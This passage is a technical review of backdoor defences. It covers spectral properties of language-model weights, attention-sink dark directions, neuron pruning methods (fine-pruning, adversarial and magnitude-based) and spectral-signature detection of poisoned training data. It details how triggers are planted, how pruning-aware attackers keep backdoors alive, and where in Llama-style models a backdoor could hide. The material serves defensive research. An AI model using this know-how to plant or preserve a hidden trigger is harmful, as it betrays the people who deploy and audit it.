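Staats and colleagues think the result arises because the up- and down-projections are not square. In a non-square matrix, every singular value starts well above zero, so training can weaken a direction relative to the others by shrinking its value. A small value can therefore be learned. In Pythia, the match between the smallest components and the activations appeared only late in training. Llama's down-projection showed no unusually small values, so the pattern isn't universal.

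In a second experiment, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions and removed groups of singular values either before or after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest tenth beforehand made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards cut accuracy sharply. According to a later version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning.

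The researchers conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small components, and they warn that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because fine-tuning can repair the damage from pruning only if the pruning comes first. The smallest components may have mattered before fine-tuning too, with fine-tuning making up for their loss. Giving both models the same training after pruning would help separate the two explanations. The warning about alignment is also an extrapolation, because BERT had learned to answer questions rather than to refuse harmful requests. Still, a defender who truncates weight matrices to remove a backdoor has reason to check that the model's safety training survived.

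Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SMoA*, repeated part of the analysis on three layers of Llama-2-7B. They too found singular values outside the random band, and the directions for these values matched the activations better than the directions for values inside the band. They measured only this match and did not test the effect of removing the components.

Values inside the band aren't necessarily safe to remove either. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. The frozen network reached 46% accuracy and the fully trained one 53.5%. They then removed singular values making up 80% of the total in those two layers. The fully trained network kept about 50% accuracy, while the frozen one fell to chance, because its later layers had learned to rely on fine details of the random layers' output.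 The baseline therefore shows where training changed the weights, but not which values the network can do without.

### Dark directions and attention sinks

One set of directions with small singular values has a known function. The last matrix in a language model, called the unembedding matrix, turns the model's running vector into a score for each possible next token. Anything written along the directions with small singular values in this matrix has little direct effect on those scores. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in Llama 2 and called them dark, by analogy with dark matter. In the 13-billion-parameter model, 256 of the running vector's 5,120 dimensions are dark.

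Some parts of the model write mostly into these directions. To test whether those parts were useless, with their output diverted to where it did no harm, Cancedda removed the dark part of the signal and measured the loss, the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the correct next token. For the feed-forward block in layer 3 (counting from zero), the loss stayed high with 95% of the directions intact and recovered only when the dark 5% were restored. In a similar test on layer 0, using the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors, the loss stayed around 9 until about 90% of the directions were restored, compared with 10.4 for guessing at random among the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

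The explanation is that at each position in the text, an attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, and often none of them is useful. Models learn to send the excess to a token where it does little harm, called an attention sink. This is usually the special token that marks the beginning of the text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward block in layer 3 creates the sink by adding a very large vector to that first token, almost all of it in dark directions. The vector remains until the last few layers erase it, but because it is dark, it hardly disturbs the prediction of the next word.

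Other cuts raised the loss much less when the sink was preserved. Cancedda kept the dark 5%, removed the next-lowest 25% of directions after layer 12, and saw the loss rise from 2.47 to 2.74. Perplexity therefore rose from about 11.8 to 15.5, which is noticeable but far from a collapse. Given a prompt about bear-watching in Alaska, the model produced a string of stray letters and numbers after a 10% cut at layer 3 that included the dark directions, but wrote a coherent paragraph about grizzly bears when a 10% cut spared them.

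Cancedda also tested whether the dark directions do anything besides sustain the sink. The test swapped the dark part of the signal between texts, token by token, instead of deleting it. The first token's vector is the same in every text, so the swap left the sink intact while scrambling the dark signal for every other token. The sharp penalty for losing the last 5% disappeared, but it returned when Cancedda deleted the dark signal from the first token alone. The dark directions therefore seem to carry little else that matters on ordinary text. That leaves room where a backdoor or latent capability could hide, but it isn't evidence that one is there.

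The sink also shows how misleading variance can be, because the model depends on this direction but the variance measured along it varies with which positions are recorded. The vector at the first position never changes, so anyone who recorded activations only there would find no variance and might conclude that the direction was idle. Pooling all positions should make the same direction dominate the variance, since the first token's vector is much larger than the others. Cancedda studied only Llama 2 models before instruction or safety training, and notes that other models may create sinks differently or not need them.

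### How many neurons never fire?

Voita and colleagues (2023) found that over 70% of neurons were silent in some layers of OPT-66B, but this figure does not describe language models in general. Even within OPT, they found dead neurons only in the first half of the network. Newer designs have far fewer. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) examined three layers of each of several models on five datasets, including reading questions, film reviews and online comments. They counted a ReLU neuron as dead if its activation was always zero, and any other neuron as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

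| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU (smooth) | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU (smooth) | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU (smooth) | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B and 7B | SiLU (smooth) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Llama, Mistral and Qwen use SwiGLU, a gated layer built on SiLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted gated design in modern language models. In the layers that Singh and Sajjad tested, these models had almost no dead neurons for a defender to prune. But the test counted a neuron as alive if even one activation, on any token, fell outside the range, so a neuron could be dormant on average and still count as alive.

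Some recent models do use ReLU or a variant of it, and most of their activations are zero at any given moment. *BitSparse* (2026) reports an average of 92.7% zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) added a small penalty on activations during training and got over 99% zeros with a negligible effect on performance. Different inputs activate different neurons, so these figures don't mean that 93% or 99% of the neurons are dispensable. Cetin and colleagues also found that some tokens activate far more neurons than average, often by orders of magnitude.

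Many rarely active neurons have functions that researchers can identify. Voita and colleagues counted 5,351 neurons in OPT-66B that each respond to only a handful of tokens, usually variants of one word. One fires on variants of "weather" and makes continuations such as "patterns" and "conditions" more likely. Other neurons respond to a token's position, not its content. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons together cover all possible positions, and none is redundant.

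All of these studies judge importance by performance on ordinary inputs. They can show that a quiet part contributes to that performance, as the hard feature and the attention sink do, but not whether a part with no visible function hides something, because a neuron that served only a backdoor would score the same as one that did nothing. A neuron's weights can sometimes rule out a backdoor. The dead neurons that Lomeli and colleagues found had incoming weights so close to zero that practically no input could activate them, so they could not be detecting a trigger. To test a silent neuron with weights of normal size, researchers need an input that activates it, and the simplest way to get one is to plant the backdoor themselves.

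## Pruning experiments on backdoored image and speech networks

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can see which neurons respond to it and what happens when those neurons are removed. Gu and colleagues found that triggers activate dormant neurons. In 2018, Liu and colleagues used this finding to develop a defence called fine-pruning, which they tested against an attacker who knew about pruning. Fine-pruning is still one of the three most common baseline defences, according to *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defence.

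### Three backdoored networks

Liu and colleagues used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer scans its input with small sets of weights called filters, and each filter produces one channel of output. In these experiments, "pruning a neuron" means removing one channel.

- The face network learned to recognize 1,283 people from 100 photos each. Its trigger was the pair of sunglasses described earlier.
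- The speech network recognized spoken digits. Its trigger was a noise pattern that made it answer with the next digit, so that a spoken "three" became 4. It learned from 3,000 clean recordings and 300 triggered ones.
- The traffic-sign network sorted signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Its trigger was the Post-It note. The training set held 6,889 images plus a mislabelled copy of each one with the note added.

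The pruning procedure needs clean data but no training:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy on clean inputs again.
3. Repeat until accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because each feature there depends on few neurons, so removing a neuron has a larger effect than it would earlier in the network.

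Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that only the trigger activated, and the attack success rate dropped while accuracy held. Finally, it began to remove neurons needed for clean inputs, and accuracy fell, which was the defender's signal to stop.

Pruning alone, limited to a loss of about 4 points of accuracy, cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. The experiments did not compare this with removing neurons at random. Still, general damage to the network would not easily lower attack success so much while keeping accuracy on clean inputs close to its original level.

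But the backdoor neurons were not the least active. The attack success rate fell sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, so a defender who removed the least active half would have left all three backdoors working. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when pruning has reached this threshold, and has to keep pruning until accuracy on clean inputs drops.

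### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues then pruned the three networks they had trained to resist pruning, in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. About 84% of the neurons in the face network's last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both kinds of input, compared with about 97% in the traffic-sign network and 85% in the speech network.

Pruning by dormancy now failed on all three networks. In the face network, accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23% by the time the attack success rate began to drop. In the speech network, lowering the success rate to 13%, as before, reduced accuracy by 55 points instead of 4. In the traffic-sign network, the success rate stayed high throughout pruning while accuracy fell. The attacker gave up little. Before any defence, accuracy on clean data was within 3 points of the original in every network, and only the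 traffic-sign backdoor became less reliable, with a success rate of 90% instead of 99%.

### Fine-tuning after pruning

Fine-pruning prunes the network, then fine-tunes it on clean data. Pruning is meant to remove the silent neurons that fine-tuning would miss, and fine-tuning is meant to reach a backdoor that the attacker has moved into active neurons. The table gives the attack success rate, with accuracy on clean data in brackets. The informed attacker expected pruning.

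| Network | Attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Original | 100% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) |
| Faces | Informed | 99.8% (97.4%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.7%) |
| Speech | Original | 77.0% (99.0%) | 43.5% (99.0%) | 2.0% (98.8%) |
| Speech | Informed | 78.0% (98.8%) | 52.0% (98.8%) | 0% (98.6%) |
| Traffic signs | Original | 99.1% (84.9%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 28.8% (87.3%) |
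| Traffic signs | Informed | 89.9% (82.0%) | 41.9% (87.2%) | 36.6% (87.4%) |

The speech results are the best evidence that pruning helps. The original attack succeeded 13% of the time after pruning alone, 43.5% after fine-tuning alone, and 2% after the two combined. The face results don't show whether pruning helps, because fine-tuning alone removed both backdoors.

On traffic signs, the attack's success rate was still 29% to 37% after fine-pruning. Any misreading counts as a success for this backdoor, which makes it harder to defend against. After fine-pruning, the original network correctly read about 62% of signs with a note, up from less than 1%. The note still had an effect, since the network correctly read 87% of signs without one.

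The speech result doesn't fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues write that when the attacker knows about the pruning defense, pruning removes only irrelevant neurons, so fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well. But on speech, the attack's success rate was 52% after fine-tuning and zero after fine-pruning. Perhaps the pruning went far enough to remove some of the shared neurons, or damaged the network enough that fine-tuning had more to repair.

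The informed attacker had also prepared only for pruning, not for the combination. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that a backdoor could survive both steps.

### Fine-pruning against more attacks

Three backdoors are a small sample. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four image datasets and four network designs. Wu and colleagues published the newest edition in a journal in August 2025, and it covers 11,492 pairings of attack and defence.

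In *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues give exact figures for fine-pruning from the benchmark's first edition. They used an 18-layer ResNet and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, and poisoned 10% of the training images. The defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The table's last column shows the share of triggered images that the network labelled correctly after fine-pruning.

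| Attack and trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning | Correct after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small white square | 95.0% | 1.5% | 57.1% | 41.6% |
| Blended: faint picture over the whole image | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| LC: small patch, poisoned images keep their true labels | 99.9% | 11.3% | 0.4% | 13.3% |
| SIG: wave pattern | 98.3% | 2.4% | 26.2% | 20.6% |
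| LF: smooth pattern | 99.3% | 78.4% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| SSBA: invisible pattern, different for each image | 97.9% | 74.8% | 83.5% | 15.4% |
| Input-aware: generated for each image | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 44.5% |
| WaNet: slight warping | 89.7% | 17.1% | 1.1% | 69.7% |

Fine-pruning nearly eliminated three of the eight backdoors, weakened two, and had little effect on the other three. It did better than fine-tuning alone against only three of the eight. On VGG-19, an older network design, it left attack success rates between 73% and 99.9%, and fine-tuning alone did better against all eight. Pruning beforehand shouldn't make fine-tuning less effective, so part of the gap may come from each method's settings, which Wu and colleagues kept fixed across experiments instead of tuning for each attack.

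The last column shows that a low attack success rate can also be misleading. After fine-pruning, the LC trigger almost never produced the attacker's label, but it still disrupted the network, which labelled only 13.3% of the triggered images correctly.

Fine-pruning's success also depended on how much of the training data the attacker had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after fine-pruning rose with the share of poisoned data and then fell sharply for many attacks. Fine-tuning alone showed the same pattern, which Wu and colleagues investigated with the LC attack. After training with 5% poisoned data, the network already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and hardly changed the neurons' activations. With 10% poisoned data, the figure was 92%, and fine-tuning changed the activations much more. *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based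 Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023) gives a similar explanation for why ordinary fine-tuning fails against the Blended attack. If this explanation is right, the fine-tuning half of the defence can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to where the backdoor is in the network.

### Pruning sensitive neurons

Later defences kept the pruning but changed how they chose the neurons. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that a small change can turn against the network. They multiply each neuron's incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$ by slightly different factors, so that its output becomes

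$$\max\big((1+\delta)\,w\cdot x + (1+\xi)\,b,\; 0\big), \qquad -\epsilon \le \delta, \xi \le \epsilon,$$

and search for the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ across the whole network that cause the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under changes of the same size. Most of those errors were the attacker's target label, although no image contained the trigger.

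Wu and Wang's explanation starts from backdoor neurons being dormant on clean images. Suppose a backdoor neuron has $w \cdot x = 3$ and $b = -3.5$ on a clean image. The sum is −0.5, so the neuron is silent. If the weights grow by 40% and the bias shrinks by 40%, the sum becomes $4.2 - 2.1 = 2.1$, and the neuron fires without the trigger. But a dormant neuron isn't necessarily sensitive to this change. A neuron with $w \cdot x = 1$ and $b = -10$ is also silent, and the same change only raises its sum to −4.6. The method finds neurons that are close to firing, or whose changes matter for some other reason, but it doesn't measure how active they are.

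To decide what to cut, the defence gives each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solves

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\,L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi}\,L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the error on clean data and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor. The left-hand term rewards masks that preserve ordinary accuracy. The right-hand term rewards masks that keep the network accurate even under the most harmful changes. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\epsilon$ to 0.4, and prune every neuron whose mask ends up below 0.2. They do no fine-tuning afterwards.

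On CIFAR-10, against six attacks and with only 500 clean images, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-pruning reduced the success rate to 21.3% and lowered accuracy by 2 points. Fine-tuning alone reduced it to 12.4% at a low learning rate and 3.0% at a higher one, but the higher learning rate lowered accuracy by 7 points.

Without the search for harmful changes, the masks barely distinguished backdoor neurons from the rest. Pruning in the order given by these masks still disabled the backdoor once more than 5% of the neurons were removed, but it also reduced accuracy on clean data.

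BackdoorBench partly confirms these results. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the same 18-layer network gave the attacker's label to at most 4.8% of triggered images for each of the eight attacks in the table above. But the pruning lowered accuracy by more than 5 points on average, well above the 1.5 that Wu and Wang reported.

Wu and Wang's own tests against Blended also show that the choice of settings has a large effect, although they describe their method as insensitive to it. With $\epsilon$ at 0.4, searching in ten steps instead of one raised the remaining success rate from 0.5% to 31%, because too many harmless neurons began to look suspicious. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the same change lowered it from 65% to 0.9%. Wu and colleagues also found that the pruning settings had a very strong effect on this defence and two others. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to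 check which setting worked.

### Pruning neurons with unusually large weights

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, from 2023, makes the network unlearn its ordinary task and then learns masks that restore performance on it. This exposes the backdoor neurons, which the defender prunes. The method tests what a neuron contributes to ordinary performance and doesn't require the neuron to be silent.

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, looked at the size of the weights instead. They removed filters one at a time from networks with six different backdoors and measured how much the loss rose on clean images and on triggered images with the attacker's label. These experiments locate a backdoor more directly than activity measurements do, because they measure how each removal changes the network's behaviour.

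Some filters mattered only for the backdoor, but others, which Li and colleagues call hybrid filters, mattered for both the backdoor and the ordinary task. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters that were equally important for ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this to weight decay. If a filter still has large weights after training but contributes little to the ordinary task, the backdoor may have kept them large.

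The core of their defence turns this into a penalty:

$$\min_{m}\Big[L(m) + \lambda \sum_{j} \lVert w_j \rVert_2\, m_j\Big],$$

where $L(m)$ is the error on clean data with the masks applied, $\lVert w_j \rVert_2$ is the overall size of filter $j$'s weights, and $\lambda$ is 0.0005. Suppose that two filters each reduce the clean error by 0.001. Keeping a filter of size 1 costs 0.0005, so it stays. Keeping a filter of size 4 costs 0.002, so its mask shrinks towards zero.

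This penalty was enough against simple attacks, but not against two more advanced ones, DFST and LIRA, whose backdoor filters could have smaller weights. Li and colleagues therefore added a step that weakens the clean filters so that the small backdoor filters stand out, and another that protects the filters that ordinary accuracy depends on most.

They compared the full method with earlier ones against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on 12 classes of ImageNet, which has larger photos. The table gives the average attack success rate, with accuracy on clean data in brackets. The averages were recalculated from the results for each attack because some averages printed in the paper don't match them.

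| Defence | What it looks for | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.4% (92.9%) | 96.7% (89.6%) |
| Fine-pruning | Low activity on clean data | 60.2% (84.4%) | 88.6% (80.8%) |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Sensitivity to changes in the weights | 14.3% (89.9%) | 16.4% (83.0%) |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Exposure through unlearning and recovery | 5.8% (91.1%) | 6.1% (86.8%) |
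| Magnitude-based pruning | Large weights for the filter's importance | 4.0% (92.2%) | 4.5% (88.7%) |

Li and colleagues designed the method in the last row, so its lead over Reconstructive Neuron Pruning may not hold in independent tests. The gap between fine-pruning and the other methods is much larger and matches Wu and Wang's results, although their comparison also favoured their own method.

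No method removed every backdoor. After magnitude-based pruning, the DFST attack still succeeded 20.4% of the time and LIRA 9.7%. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, one attack that the method handled badly on both datasets still succeeded 77.4% of the time. Backdoors were also harder to remove from lightly poisoned networks. When only 250 images carried the BadNets trigger, magnitude-based pruning left an attack success rate of 10.4% and reduced accuracy by more than 6 points. With 5,000 poisoned images, the success rate fell to 0.5% and accuracy dropped by less than half a point.

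### Dormant, sensitive or large?

A single neuron can have all three properties. For example, a neuron with large incoming weights and a large negative bias could stay inactive on clean images, fire strongly on the trigger, and fire without the trigger after only a small perturbation. The three selection rules may therefore often pick the same neurons, and the success of one doesn't refute the others.

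Dormancy has the weakest support as a general description of backdoor neurons. Liu and colleagues trained working backdoors without dormant neurons, and Li and colleagues found hybrid filters that contribute to ordinary accuracy even though no attacker had arranged this to defeat pruning. DFST and LIRA show that backdoor neurons don't always have large weights either. Sensitivity has the better record in BackdoorBench, but Wu and Wang found that harmless neurons can also be sensitive.

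The comparisons are also a somewhat unfair test of dormancy, because fine-pruning examines only the last convolutional layer, while the newer methods can prune throughout the network. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, Wu and Wang cut the attack success rate to 0.4% by removing two neurons from the second layer, with 99% accuracy on clean data. Removing 150 neurons from a later layer left a success rate of 4.4% and lowered accuracy to 92.5%. A dormancy rule applied to every layer might do better than fine-pruning, but these comparisons don't include one.

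Adversarial Neuron Pruning disabled the Blended attack by removing about 5% of the neurons in an 18-layer ResNet (233 of 4,810). Magnitude-based pruning removed only 30 filters from each network. Liu and colleagues, who pruned dormant neurons, had to remove more than two-thirds of a layer. They used different networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that most of the neurons that dormancy pruning removes have nothing to do with the backdoor.

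Results for fine-pruning vary widely between research groups, which used different amounts of clean data and different settings. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with 18-layer ResNets, fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 5.3% in Wu and Wang's tests, 25.3% in Li and colleagues' and 57.1% in BackdoorBench. Against WaNet, the rate was 1.1% in BackdoorBench and 69.7% in Li and colleagues' tests. All three groups found that fine-pruning left most of the Blended backdoor in place.

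Newer defences tend to combine pruning with other steps. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) first identifies the attacker's target class. It then trains the network to score that class well below the others on clean images of those other classes, so that the shift caused by a trigger is too small to change the answer, and finally prunes selected channels. Much of the protection comes from the training step, which doesn't require finding every neuron involved in the backdoor.

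### Small networks and easy datasets

Most of this evidence comes from networks that are tiny by current standards. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million weights, roughly 700 times fewer than Llama-3.1-8B. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of backdoor defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, while only about 20% of the papers used the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Tests against attackers who know the defence were rare, so the early one by Liu and colleagues is unusual. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that good performance on easy datasets did not carry over to harder ones.

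The other comparisons show the same pattern. In Li and colleagues' tests, fine-pruning left an average attack success rate of 60% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on the ImageNet subset. Wu and colleagues found that most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on their three easier datasets.

Transformers raise further problems. In BackdoorBench's first edition, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored vision transformers, which process images, with the same settings they used for their other networks. Against five of six attacks, accuracy on clean data fell from at least 86% to below 46%. Better settings might avoid this, but the result shows that even the fine-tuning step of fine-pruning doesn't always carry over to transformers unchanged. The benchmark's version of Adversarial Neuron Pruning also depends on batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel using statistics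 from many inputs. Current language models normalize their activations differently, so a defender would have to adapt the method to use it on them.

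## Spectral signatures: finding poisoned training examples

Instead of pruning a backdoored network, a developer who still has the training data can find the poisoned examples, delete them and train a new network on the rest. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced an influential method of this kind. The developer uses the backdoored network only to find the poisoned examples, then discards it. Because the method needs the training data, it can't help someone who has downloaded only the finished model, which is the situation fine-pruning addresses. It also assumes that the attacker tampered with the data but did not control the training.

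Tran and colleagues look for poisoned examples along the direction in which a class's activations vary most, rather than least, because the activations come from both triggered and clean inputs. They call the trace that poisoned examples leave along this direction a spectral signature.

### The algorithm

The developer picks a late layer of the network, assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and follows these steps:

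1. Train a network on the whole suspect training set.
2. Take all $n$ training examples with one label, such as "bird", and record the layer's activations on them, $h_1, \dots, h_n$.
3. Subtract the average activation $\bar h$ from each, so that the points are centred on zero.
4. Stack the centred activations as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector $v$. This is the class's first principal component.
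5. Give each example the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then train a new network from random weights on the remaining data.

Suppose a class has 20 examples, where 19 clean ones have a projection of 0 onto $v$ and a poisoned one has a projection of 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean example scores $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and the poisoned one scores $9.5^2 = 90.25$. Squaring is necessary because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the projections of poisoned examples may be large and positive or large and negative.

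The factor of 1.5 allows for clean examples that score higher than poisoned ones. Since the developer doesn't know which label the attacker chose, they remove examples from every class. On CIFAR-10, guarding against 250 poisoned images means deleting 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all.

Tran and colleagues expect poisoned examples to stand out because the trigger alone predicts the attacker's label, so training leads the network to amplify the trigger's signal. The procedure failed when they tried it on raw pixels because the signal there was too weak.

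### How far apart the two groups must be

A lemma gives a condition under which the scores separate clean from poisoned examples. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples in a class, and let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class. Let $\sigma^2$ be a limit that neither group's variance exceeds in any direction. The condition is

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

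If this condition holds, there is a threshold with a fraction smaller than $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples above it and a fraction smaller than $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples below it. At 5% poison, the clean and poisoned averages must be at least $\sqrt{6/0.05} \approx 11$ standard deviations apart, and at 1%, about 24.5. These distances assume unlimited data. For a finite training set, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with a 10, which raises the distances to about 14 and 32.

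The proof works by splitting up the variance of the mixed class. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two averages, the covariance matrix of the mixture is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

where $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the covariances of the two groups. The first two terms together add at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. At 5% poison and the minimum distance, the last term adds $5.7\sigma^2$ along $\Delta$. The top direction therefore has to lie close to $\Delta$, within about 25 degrees, and along it the two averages are still at least $9.9\sigma$ apart.

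Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution and implies that at most 5% of a group lies more than about $4.5\sigma$ from the group's average. The clean examples are centred about $0.5\sigma$ from the overall average and the poisoned ones about $9.4\sigma$ from it, so a threshold near $5\sigma$ from the overall average misclassifies at most 5% of each group.

With 5,000 clean images and 250 poisoned ones, this guarantee allows nearly 250 clean images to score above the threshold, so deleting the 375 highest-scoring images could still miss some of the poisoned ones. But Chebyshev's inequality covers the worst possible distribution, so real results can be much better.

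### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean images per class. They marked images of one class with a coloured pixel, an X or an L, and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set labelled as another class.

In the 16 main experiments, networks trained without a defence gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of triggered test images. One round of deletion removed every poisoned image in nine experiments and left at most 57 in the others. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. The success rate fell to 2% even in the experiment where 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, so the defence can work without removing them all.

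The singular values show the signature directly:

| Class | Top singular value, clean | With poison | Second singular value, clean | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, with marked planes added | 1,194 | 1,613 | 1,116 | 1,207 |
| Cats, with marked cars added | 1,017 | 1,884 | 892 | 1,031 |

The same experiments allow a rough check of the lemma's condition. Adding the marked planes moved the average of the bird class by 6.2 units. If there were 500 of them, they made up one-eleventh of the class, so their own average was about 68 units from that of the clean birds. The clean birds' standard deviation in their most variable direction was about 17 units (1,194 divided by $\sqrt{5{,}000}$), so the two groups were about 4 standard deviations apart. For the cars and cats, the distance was 5.6 standard deviations. Both distances are below the 8.1 that the lemma requires at that poison share,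 so the signature was visible even though the condition that guarantees it did not hold.

Poisoned examples should be harder to detect in a class that is already varied. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets and planted backdoors that made the model classify cars as pets or pets as cars. At most six poisoned images remained after deletion, and the attack success rate after retraining was 0.3% or less.

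### Poison outside the top direction

The lemma compares the distance between the groups with the variance along the class's most variable direction, which may be unrelated to the trigger. Suppose the clean activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and the trigger shifts 5% of the examples by 12 along the second axis. The variance of the mixture along the second axis is $1 + 144 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 7.8$. The top direction is still the first axis, along which poisoned and clean examples look alike.

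SPECTRE, a defence from 2021, deals with this by whitening the activations, or rescaling them so that the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, it would divide the first axis by 10 and leave the second unchanged. The variances become 1 and 7.8, so the poison is now in the direction of highest variance. The shift of 12 also now exceeds the 11 standard deviations that the lemma requires. Before whitening, the shift would have had to be about 110.

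But the developer doesn't know which examples are clean, and whitening with the covariance of the whole class would set the variance to 1 along both axes and erase the signal. SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean covariance with a robust method that repeatedly discards points too extreme for a bell-shaped distribution. If the activations have thousands of dimensions, this estimate needs far more examples than a class contains, so SPECTRE first keeps only the top $k$ principal components. After whitening, it scores each example along several directions, giving more weight to directions with more excess variance. It then deletes the highest-scoring examples, removing 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples, as before.

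The SPECTRE paper compares its method with the single-direction method on CIFAR-10, using trucks mislabelled as deer. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned image carries one of three pixels, which spreads the signature over several directions. The attacker uses all three pixels together once the network is trained. The periodic attack adds a faint wave to the image.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Success, no defence | After single-direction removal | After SPECTRE |
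|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Periodic | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Periodic | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% |

When the training set contained 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, the single-direction method deleted only clean images, which raised the poisoned share of the class and may have helped the attack. Robust whitening accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. In a separate comparison with 250 poisoned images of the same kind, SPECTRE's designers found 131 without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with robust whitening. With 125 poisoned images, the counts were 0, 51 and 124.

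The designers report that signatures commonly lie in low-variance directions, which supports the idea that backdoors hide there. But the variance is low only compared with the top directions. The layer had 4,096 dimensions, and SPECTRE searched only about the top 100. Against one weak attack, with 31 poisoned images, it worked best when it used at least 85 directions. The signature therefore ranked well below the top but far from the bottom. Spectral pruning that kept the top 100 directions of the same data would probably have kept much of the signature too.

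SPECTRE also failed on some other pairs of labels. When the three-pixel attack made the network label planes as trucks, SPECTRE caught 374 of 500 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time. When the attack made the network label dogs as cats, SPECTRE caught 1 of 125, and the attack still succeeded 66.8% of the time. SPECTRE's designers suspect that in these cases the network had already merged clean and poisoned examples before the layer they examined.

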